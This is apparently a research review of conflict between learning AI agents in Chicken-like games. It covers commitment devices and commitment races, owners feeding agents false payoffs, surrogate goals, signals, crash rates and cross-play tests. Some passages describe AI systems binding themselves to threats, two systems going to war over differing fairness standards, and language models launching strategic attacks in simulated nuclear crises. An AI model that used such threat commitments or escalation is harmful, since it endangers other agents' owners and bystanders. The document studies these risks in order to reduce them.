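Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studied games in which players can first commit to some of their strategies and then play the game that remains. Suppose both players of Chicken decide at the same time whether to rule out swerving. If only one does, it gets 40 and the other swerves and gets 0. If both do, they crash. If neither does, they play ordinary Chicken, where the mixed equilibrium gives each 22.5.

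| | Column player stays free | Column player rules out swerving |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player stays free** | 22.5, 22.5 | 0, 40 |
| **Row player rules out swerving** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

The choice to commit is therefore another game of Chicken, with a smaller reward for restraint. In its mixed equilibrium, each player binds itself with probability 17.5/(17.5 + 30), or 37%. Both bind themselves and crash 13.6% of the time, and two players who stay free still sometimes crash. The overall chance of a crash is 16%, compared with 6.25% without the device, and each player's expected payoff falls from 22.5 to 14.2. In other equilibria, only one player binds itself and nobody crashes, but the players have no way to settle which of them it should be.

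A player can't solve this by binding itself to swerve, because the other would then go straight. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, found that players generally gain little if they must either fix a single action or stay completely flexible. More outcomes become possible when actions lie on a scale and players can rule out part of it. For example, two countries that compete for business by cutting taxes could each limit how far they will cut. Even then, both players would usually be better off with some other outcome, and committing in several steps doesn't help.

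### Yielding only if the other does

Conditional commitments can do better. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. The couple's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, but hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both can safely hire one.

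Now suppose the players in Chicken choose between similar devices. A flexible device swerves if the other player also has a flexible device and goes straight otherwise. The table shows the row player's payoff.

| Row player's choice | Against a flexible device | Against a tough device |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible device | 30 | −30 |
| Tough device | −30 | −30 |
| Always swerve, without a device | 0 | 0 |

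If both players choose flexible devices, both swerve and neither can gain by changing. But a flexible device is no longer safe against every opponent, because "I swerve if you do" includes a threat to go straight if you don't.

A milder threat would be enough to remove the reward for being tough. Suppose the device goes straight with probability *y* against a tough opponent and swerves otherwise. The opponent's expected payoff is then 40(1 − *y*) − 30*y* = 40 − 70*y*, which is less than the 30 it could get with a flexible device if *y* is above 1/7. Going straight 15% of the time is therefore enough, and a device that does so loses 4.5 on average, instead of 30, if it still meets a tough opponent.

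Devices that respond to each other can easily produce circular instructions. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. They avoid the problem by making each device respond to the other device itself rather than to the action that device produces. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a similar approach in which computer programs read each other's code before acting. In the simplest version, a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so in Chicken a trivial difference between two such programs could cause a crash.

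The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows that a suitable set of conditional commitment devices can make any average payoffs an equilibrium, provided that the players could reach those payoffs by coordinating their actions and each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. This holds even if players remain free not to use a device. In Chicken, a player can guarantee itself 0 by swerving, so the theorem covers the outcome in which both always swerve and get 30, but also one in which they crash half the time and average 0.

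The proof uses a device that would be dangerous in Chicken. Each player names an agreement, a random number and a fallback action. If both name the same agreement, the two numbers together determine the outcome, so neither player can bias it. If they name different agreements, both take their fallback actions, which in equilibrium are the ones that hurt the other player most. In Chicken, that means going straight, so two players could crash because one named "both swerve" and the other named "toss a coin to decide who swerves". Kalai and colleagues expect players who can talk beforehand to name the same agreement fairly often.

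Private information is another difficulty, because a player may not want to reveal how much it would lose in a crash. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton let players make disclosure conditional too. They give examples where conditional disclosure removes all avoidable waste but being able to disclose unconditionally would not. Their devices are mathematical abstractions, so agents would still need a practical way to build them.

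### Can agents learn to make agreements?

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to use a conditional commitment device. In every round, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all the agents commit, the environment makes them carry out their proposals; otherwise, they all choose freely. No agent can bind itself alone, so none can use the device to force another to yield.

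Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and how to act without an agreement. Unlike an independent learner, it also considers how changing its proposal would affect the chance that others accept it. This requires access to the others' policies or estimates of them. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave anyone worse off than acting freely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with a commitment device learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it. They still learned to defect when there was no agreement, and to reject agreements with a partner that proposed to defect. Independent learners trained on the same game without the device ended up defecting.

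Another game had no single-round agreement that would benefit both agents. If one gave way, it lost 1 and the other gained 2. When Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns. In a third game, up to ten agents decided whether to contribute to a common pool, and they agreed on joint proposals more than 99% of the time.

None of the main experiments used Chicken, where an agent may have more to gain by refusing an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma they used, each agent gets −2 without an agreement and −1 with one, so both benefit. In Chicken, two independent learners usually settle into fixed roles, and the bold one would refuse an agreement that lowered its payoff from 40 to 30. The agents would have to agree before these roles formed, or the cautious agent would have to pay the bold one to swerve. Any payment between 10 and 30 would leave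 both better off, but the agents in these experiments could propose only actions, not payments.

### Racing to commit first

AI agents might eventually have much stronger commitment devices than people do. They could let others inspect their code, modify themselves so that they cannot change their minds, or use cryptography to prove facts about their policies. But devices that make promises credible also make threats credible. In a game of chicken, an agent could use the same device to commit to swerving if the other agent does, or to going straight unless the other agent pays it.

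Publishing an agent's code makes a commitment credible only if the other side can check that the code controls what the agent does. Some commitments may even be harder for AI agents to make than for people. People show anger in ways that are hard to fake, which can make their threats more believable, and AI agents have no equivalent.

Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that agents who care only about consequences have a strong reason to commit early. Such an agent will usually yield to a commitment it knows about, so each side gains by committing first, before it learns what the other has done.

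"First" here refers to what each agent knows, not to clock time, so an agent that refuses to look at its opponent's policy until it has bound itself is in effect moving first. The danger is that agents will commit before thinking carefully. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. Their definitions of fairness differ slightly, so when they meet, each sees the other's demands as bullying and they go to war.

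Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, and he bases his argument on reasoning, not experiments with trained agents. One reply is that racing benefits an agent only against opponents who always give in. An agent that goes straight 15% of the time against a committed opponent, as in the calculation above, would remove the reward for racing. But it would have to adopt this policy before it met the opponent, and the opponent would have to know about it. The two would also need similar ideas of a fair outcome, or each might treat an ordinary offer as a threat.

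A more optimistic post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally claimed that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by committing before simulating its opponent. An April 2025 update withdrew that claim because of a potentially fatal flaw. The post still claims that its proposed solution could stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

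Commitments are also less useful when opponents cannot observe them clearly. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Bagwell found that even a slight chance of misreading the first move can eliminate the advantage of moving first. In Chicken, a player that expects its opponent to swerve may dismiss evidence of a commitment as an error. The opponent then has less reason to race to commit first, but if it commits anyway, the two may crash.

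A compulsory delay before commitments become binding might also help, because each player could use that time to see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But the players might then compete to be the last to withdraw.

### Giving an agent the wrong goal

People can also commit themselves by giving a delegate instructions that cannot be changed. A learning agent seems less suitable for this because it adapts to its opponent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that a learning agent's owner can still gain an advantage by giving it false information about the payoffs.

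In one example, two firms each delegate production decisions to a learning agent. The market price is 1 minus the firms' combined output, and each unit costs 1/2 to produce. The owners tell their agents what production costs, and the agents then learn how much to produce.

| Reported cost per unit | A's output | B's output | A's true profit | B's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
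| A reports 3/8, B reports 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If A's owner reports a cost that is too low, A's agent produces too much. This lowers the price, and B's agent learns to produce less, so A earns more overall. Neither agent is trying to influence the other, but A's owner understands how B's agent will adapt. If both owners underreport their costs, both earn less than if they had reported them truthfully.

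Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which misinforming agents leaves both owners better off. In a class of games similar to matching pennies, one owner can gain by misinforming its agent, but when both choose their best reports, they get the same payoffs as they would if both were truthful.

They didn't analyse Chicken, but their model suggests a simple strategy. An owner could tell its agent that a crash is worth 10 instead of −30. Going straight would then seem better whatever the other agent did, so the misinformed agent would never learn to swerve. If the other agent had the correct payoffs, it would learn to yield, and the dishonest owner would get 40.

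If both owners did this, their agents would crash in every round. Further training wouldn't stop the crashes, because each agent would record a payoff of 10 while its owner lost 30. If both owners told the truth and their agents settled into fixed roles, each owner would average 20. The owners are therefore playing Chicken, like the developers who choose between LOLA and independent learners. In the mixed equilibrium, each owner lies with probability 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, so both owners lie in 16% of pairs and their agents crash in every round.

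### Making threats less harmful

Some proposals aim to reduce the damage from threats between agents rather than prevent the threats. One is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something it does not value but defends as though it did. For example, an agent might treat the deletion of a worthless file as a serious loss. If threatening the file is slightly easier than threatening something the agent values, a rational opponent will threaten the file instead. If the agent refuses to give in and the opponent carries out the threat, no real harm is done.

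A safe Pareto improvement is a more general arrangement of this kind. The owners change how their agents interact so that every owner does at least as well, however the original contest would have ended. Suppose two agents playing Chicken have a mock crash in which each owner loses 5 instead of 30, but the agents still act as if the loss were 30. If they play the mixed equilibrium, they still crash in one of every sixteen rounds on average, and each owner's expected payoff rises from 22.5 to 24.1. The owners don't need to predict which agent would yield, because the smaller loss can only help them.

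This works only if the agents keep treating the mock crash as a serious loss. If they learned its true payoff, each would go straight with probability 10/(10 + 5), or 2/3, in the new mixed equilibrium. They would crash in 44% of rounds, and each owner's expected payoff would fall to 10, compared with 22.5 if crashes were real.

Each owner would also be tempted to tell only its own agent the true loss from the mock crash. With independent learners, this would usually make that agent bolder and teach the other to yield, so the owners would need to verify that both agents still treated the crash as a serious loss.

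Surrogate goals have a similar problem, because an opponent will threaten the agent's real goals unless it believes the agent will give in just as readily to threats against the surrogate. If the surrogate goal makes threats too easy to make, the agent may face more of them and lose resources by giving in. An agent might also adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, and each new one could make threats easier still.

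### A signal that tells each player what to do

Players can sometimes avoid a crash without binding themselves, for example by following private recommendations from a random signal. In the table, the signal never recommends that both players go straight.

| Row player's recommendation | Column player's recommendation | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Swerve | 60% | 30, 30 |
| Swerve | Go straight | 20% | 0, 40 |
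| Go straight | Swerve | 20% | 40, 0 |

A player told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it gets 40 by obeying and 30 by swerving. A player told to swerve knows that the other was also told to swerve with probability 0.6/0.8, or 3/4. Swerving gives it an expected 30 × 3/4 = 22.5, and going straight gives it 40 × 3/4 − 30 × 1/4, which is also 22.5. Neither player can gain by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each player expects 26, and they never crash.

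With these payoffs, the signal can recommend that both players swerve at most 60% of the time. Above that, a player told to swerve would do better by going straight. At exactly 60%, that player is indifferent, so a small error could lead it to disobey. A signal that recommends swerving to both players 50% of the time, and each one-sided outcome 25% of the time, would be more reliable. Each player's expected payoff would then be 25, and a player told to swerve would lose 3.3 on average by disobeying.

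The recommendations must be private, because if the players could see that both had been told to swerve, each would want to go straight. A public signal, such as a traffic light, can still prevent crashes by indicating which player should go, but each player then averages only 20 if they win equally often.

Kalai and colleagues note that supplying the signal also requires an impartial mediator or a system that produces suitable signals without one. The players' obedience doesn't prove that a mediator is impartial, because both would still do best to obey a mediator who always told the same player to go straight.

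Kalai and colleagues propose a contract that lets players toss a public coin without a mediator. Each player secretly chooses 1 or 2. If the numbers match, one player gets its way, and if they differ, the other does. A player that chooses at random has an equal chance of winning, whatever the other chooses. The players can also exchange their choices openly, by each sending a large number that is the product of two or three primes, depending on the choice. Only the sender can easily tell how many primes there are, and it can prove this later by revealing them. Unlike the private signal, this method relies on a binding contract.

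Learning agents won't necessarily discover a useful convention. Kolumbus and Nisan explain that many learning algorithms keep regret low, which means an agent could not have done much better by playing one fixed action throughout. When each player has two actions, the overall record of play between such agents approaches a correlated equilibrium. But a correlated equilibrium can consist of one player always yielding to the other, so this result does not show that the agents will learn to share the gains.

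Even giving the agents a signal may not be enough. Suppose two independent learners receive the private recommendations in the table. For each recommendation, a learner has a separate probability of going straight, which it updates with a step size of 0.01. If all of A's probabilities start at 0.51 and all of B's at 0.49, then after 36 updates A always goes straight and B always swerves, whatever the signal. This happens because the small initial difference between their probabilities grows much faster than their tendency to follow the recommendations.

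The designer could instead train both agents to obey the signal before letting them learn from the game's payoffs. With the safer 50% signal, neither would then have a reason to disobey. But an owner could still send an agent that always goes straight. Against a partner that kept obeying the 60% signal, this agent would average 26, the same as if it obeyed, and crash in a fifth of rounds. If the partner kept learning, it would soon swerve every time, and the first agent would get 40 a round.

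## How likely is mutual harm?

The rate of mutual harm depends on the learning algorithm, even when the payoffs are the same. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents crashed in 86% of rounds, while two M-FOS agents crashed in about 0.01%. Among agents that don't try to shape each other's learning, the chance of a crash also depends on whether they randomise, explore or play unfamiliar partners. The table gives calculated rates for Hutter's payoffs, where each player loses 30 in a crash, and for a version where each loses 300. Expected damage is the chance of a crash multiplied by that loss.

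| Situation | Chance of a crash, loss of 30 | Expected damage | Chance of a crash, loss of 300 | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round at the mixed equilibrium | 6.25% | 1.9 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Contest that lasts until someone yields | 40% | 12 | 6.25% | 18.8 |
| Fixed roles, 10% of actions random | 4.75% | 1.4 | 4.75% | 14.3 |
| Agents from separately trained pairs | 25% | 7.5 | 25% | 75 |

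### Does a worse disaster make players safer?

Making the disaster worse makes it less likely in both equilibria in the table, but reduces the expected damage only in the single round. There, each player goes straight with probability 10/(10 + *L*), where *L* is the loss from a crash. When *L* is large, the chance of a crash is therefore about 100/*L*² and the expected damage is about 100/*L*.

In a contest that lasts until someone yields, the chance of disaster is *V*/(*V* + 2*D*). This chance falls more slowly than the loss *D* grows, so the expected damage rises towards *V*/2, or 20 with these payoffs.

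These rates apply to players who know how bad the disaster is and randomise accordingly. Two independent learners that have settled into fixed roles and stopped acting at random never crash, however bad the disaster would be.

### Crashes during training

Agents crash while settling into their roles. In the earlier numerical run, where one agent started slightly bolder than the other, the chances of a crash at each update add up to 0.95. If the agents play 1,000 rounds between updates, they crash about 950 times before their roles are settled. These crashes do no harm in a simulator but would be unacceptable for agents learning on real roads.

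Exploration causes crashes even after roles have settled. Suppose each agent picks one of its two actions at random 10% of the time. The bold agent then goes straight in 95% of rounds and the cautious one in 5%, so they crash in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of rounds. With 1% exploration, the rate is about 0.5%.

Increasing the loss from a crash can change what an agent learns to do, though not how often it acts at random. Against a partner that goes straight in 5% of rounds, the bold agent earns an average of 38 − 0.05*L* by going straight, where *L* is the loss from a crash, and 28.5 by swerving. Swerving is better when *L* exceeds 190. Both agents then swerve except when acting at random, and they crash in 0.05² = 0.25% of rounds.

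So if the loss from a crash is 300, agents that keep learning could bring the crash rate well below the 4.75% in the table. But as long as they explore this much, the rate can't fall below 0.25%, however large the loss. At that rate, a loss of 30,000 per crash would mean an expected loss of 75 a round.

The rate also depends on how long an agent has to correct a mistake. If a cautious agent has to choose the wrong action three times in a row to crash, 10% exploration causes a crash in only about 0.01% of encounters.

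A developer can switch off exploration before deploying an agent, but this makes it harder for the agent to discover better behaviour. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect agents that adapt after deployment to have a competitive advantage over those that don't. If this is right, developers will have a reason to leave some exploration on.

### When two bold agents meet

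Training in pairs creates another danger that appears only when agents meet others they didn't train with. Suppose many pairs have each settled at random into one bold and one cautious agent. In cross-play, an agent from one pair meets an agent from another. In a quarter of these pairings both agents are bold, and if their weights are frozen, they crash in every round. In another quarter both are cautious and get 30 each. Overall, an agent averages 10 a round, compared with 20 in the original pairs.

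If the penalty for a crash is 300 instead, the average falls to −57.5, but a quarter of pairings still crash, because the bold agents trained with partners that always yielded. Further training would eventually stop the crashes, though perhaps not quickly.

Developers could easily make this worse when they choose which agent to deploy. In each pair, the bold agent earned 40 a round and the cautious one nothing, so a developer who looks only at training rewards will pick the bold one. If each developer does so 90% of the time, 81% of pairings between their agents will crash.

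Testing an agent against a copy of itself would reveal this problem immediately, because two copies of a bold agent crash in every round. An agent that passes this test could still crash with another developer's agent, because the two copies might rely on a convention that the other agent never learned.

### Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar partners

In the version of Chicken in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, eight agents on a map collect red items, which stand for hawk, and green items, which stand for dove. An agent starts an encounter by firing a beam at another. Each agent's mix of items determines how hawkishly it plays. Two pure doves get 3 each, two pure hawks get nothing, and a pure hawk gets 5 against a pure dove, which gets 2. Agents can't see what others are carrying, so they have to watch what the others collect.

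Yielding is worse for a player in this game than the payoffs suggest. The player with the lower reward from an encounter loses its items and leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the rewards are equal, the player that fired the beam stays and the other leaves. A dove that meets a hawk gets 2 but misses a fifth of the episode, while a hawk that fires at another hawk gets nothing and keeps playing. The worst outcome is also mild, since two hawks earn nothing but lose no reward.

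The researchers trained groups of eight agents with three algorithms (A3C, OPRE and V-MPO). They also trained versions in which the whole group shared its rewards. The table shows the tested agents' average total reward per episode.

| Partners in the test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Versions with shared rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents it trained with | 15.6 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 22.3 to 24.7 |
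| Seven doves | 70.2 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 21.2 to 33.7 |
| Three hawks and four fellow trainees | 11.9 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 10.8 to 11.2 |
| Seven copies of itself | 14.8 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 21.1 to 21.7 |

V-MPO earned the most among doves and the least in every other row, as one would expect if it had learned to play hawk most often. But the researchers trained each group only once, so the ranking of the algorithms could easily be due to chance.

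Agents that had shared rewards during training did much better with their own kind and much worse among doves, where they failed to exploit partners that always yielded. Sharing made little difference against hawks. None of these agents did as well against hawks as one trained specifically for that test, which earned 14.1.

Researchers cannot convert the scores into crash rates. An agent can score badly because it met other hawks, collected items slowly, started few encounters or spent much of the episode out of the game. The simulator records every encounter, so researchers could instead count the ones between hawks.

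A later method shows why the choice of test matters. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) saved its agents' policies throughout training and sorted them by the reward they had earned. In about half of the training episodes, it replaced the agents' current policies with a random selection of saved ones, so that agents met both weak and strong partners. For Chicken, the paper reports results from one of Melting Pot's tests, in which a lone agent plays among seven doves, and the method clearly outperformed the alternatives there.

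The best strategy in that test is to play hawk, so the result shows that agents learned to exploit cautious strangers, but not that they would avoid a crash with bold ones. The comparison with other methods is also hard to interpret. OPRE scored 72.4 in the original experiments but did little better than chance in those of Qiu and colleagues, who trained for only about a fifth as long. The shorter training may explain much of the difference.

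### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Two agents can also fail to reach a good outcome because they have different standards of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using a repeated game where two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. A reasonable person could defend either Bach or Stravinsky as the fair choice, since Bach gives the highest total and Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most.

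Some agents had an explicit standard, such as maximising the total reward or penalising inequality. They learned a cooperative policy that followed the standard and a separate policy for punishing a partner that cheated. Other agents used LOLA and had no explicit standard.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, agents did slightly worse with partners they hadn't trained with if both used the same standard for choosing among them, and much worse if their standards differed. LOLA agents from different training runs also failed to coordinate with each other, because the runs had settled on different outcomes.

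In a more complicated game, two agents collected coins on a grid. They had to pick up some coins together, which gave the highest total reward but favoured one of them. Other coins were available to only one agent. The table shows how well pairs did, where 1 is the best result under either standard and 0 is a complete failure of cooperation. Because the game favours one agent, swapping the two standards can change the result.

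| First agent's standard | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards led to failure in one arrangement (0.12) but not in the other (0.92), probably because the agents clash only when each one, following its own standard, takes more than the other's standard permits. If the disadvantaged agent's standard is lower inequality, it takes some extra coins, and a partner whose standard is the highest total punishes it for cheating. When the standards are swapped, the favoured agent would let its partner take some extra coins, but the partner doesn't take them.

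Agents that accept either standard first check whether a partner is following another standard they recognise. If so, they choose again at random from their own list instead of punishing the partner. Just one such agent raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69.

A flexible agent ends up following the standard of a partner that never changes, so each owner has a reason to deploy a rigid agent. Suppose two flexible agents in the Bach or Stravinsky game settle on each outcome equally often and lose little time doing so.

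| | Second agent flexible | Second agent rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The owners are now playing Chicken, where deploying a rigid agent corresponds to going straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each owner deploys a rigid agent a third of the time, and the agents fail to coordinate in one pairing out of nine.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that agents with different standards can end up punishing each other for the rest of the game. In Chicken, this could lead to repeated crashes. Suppose A's standard is that the players take turns going straight, starting with A, while B's is that both always swerve. Each punishes any violation of its standard by going straight forever.

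In the first round, A goes straight and B swerves. B treats this as a violation and goes straight from then on. A swerves in the second round because it expects B to go straight. In the third round, A takes its turn to go straight, and they crash. A now treats B's move as a violation too, and they crash in every later round, although each would have cooperated with a partner that shared its standard.

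This resembles Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems that go to war over slightly different definitions of fairness. The experiments make such a disagreement more plausible, but they don't make war more plausible, because the agents could lose only the rewards of cooperation.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

Several experiments changed one factor at a time and observed how the agents' behaviour changed.

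| Factor | What researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Rachum and colleagues made opponents harder to recognise | Differences in boldness within pairs shrank |
| Memory | Hutter compared a single round with a repeated game | Both agents swerved more often in the repeated game |
| Look-ahead rate | Hutter varied how far LOLA and SOS agents looked ahead | At high rates, first-order versions often crashed |
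| Payoffs | Ding and colleagues varied the gain from going straight | Bold agents with more to gain were more likely to keep their roles after a disturbance |
| Fairness standard | Stastny and colleagues paired agents with the same or different standards | Different standards often prevented cooperation |

The effect of making a crash worse is much less certain. Ding and colleagues changed the other payoffs but kept the payoff from a crash at zero. The experiments by Hutter, Rachum, Lu, Garcia Segura and their colleagues used different penalties for a crash, but also different algorithms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the penalty. The claim that learners will crash less often when a crash is worse therefore rests mainly on equilibrium calculations, which describe independent learners poorly.

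The effect of larger losses on how often agents crash would be easy to test. A researcher could train the same agents with crash losses of 30, 300 and 3,000, then count crashes before their roles settle, while they explore, and when they meet agents they did not train with. Each loss would need many training runs, because a single pair that fails to settle could account for most of the crashes.

The support for some other causes of mutual harm is also theoretical. In models, players who hide how much they would lose may hold out longer, and a few obstinate players can lead others to imitate them. Kokotajlo's argument about racing to commit first has even less experimental support.

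### Why simulated rates don't carry over to real systems

A simulated crash rate of 6.25% is per contest, and real agents might seldom get into contests. Suppose a company's agents meet other agents a million times a day. If one meeting in 10,000 turns into a contest like Chicken, a 6.25% crash rate means about six crashes a day. If only one meeting in a million does, there would be about one crash every 16 days. Simulations usually force agents into a contest every round, so they can't show how often agents would otherwise get into one.

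In a simulation, the researcher also chooses the loss from a crash, and the agent can experience it thousands of times. A deployed agent's reward may leave out most of the harm its owner or bystanders would suffer. If the crash is bad enough, the agent may also have no later round in which to use what it learned.

Copying makes an average crash rate misleading because the crashes can all happen together. As Hammond and colleagues point out, a developer can run millions of copies of an AI system after training it once. Suppose two companies each copy one policy to all their agents. The two policies come from separately trained pairs, with roles assigned by chance. If both policies are bold, which has a one in four chance, every contest between the two fleets ends in a crash. Otherwise none does, so the average rate is still 25%.

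Rare disasters are also hard to measure. Soni and Fox's vehicle had no collisions in 540 crossings, but even if its passenger had never intervened, that record would be consistent with a true collision rate as high as 0.55%. If crashes occurred at the equilibrium rate for a loss of 300, about 0.1%, researchers would need roughly 2,900 contests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

With language models, the rate of mutual harm also depends on what counts as mutual harm. None of Payne's 21 nuclear crisis games ended in mutual destruction as the rules defined it, but three (14%) included a full strategic attack. Neither figure estimates the chance of nuclear war if a government used these models, because the rules rewarded escalation and people would probably have some control over the decision.

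Hammond and colleagues call for research on how well multi-agent tests match real deployments. They note that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, and that existing systems with several advanced agents are rare or run in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Warehouse records could show whether a simulator predicts collisions there, but they would reveal little about agents whose owners each want the other to yield, because the agents in a warehouse usually work for the same owner.
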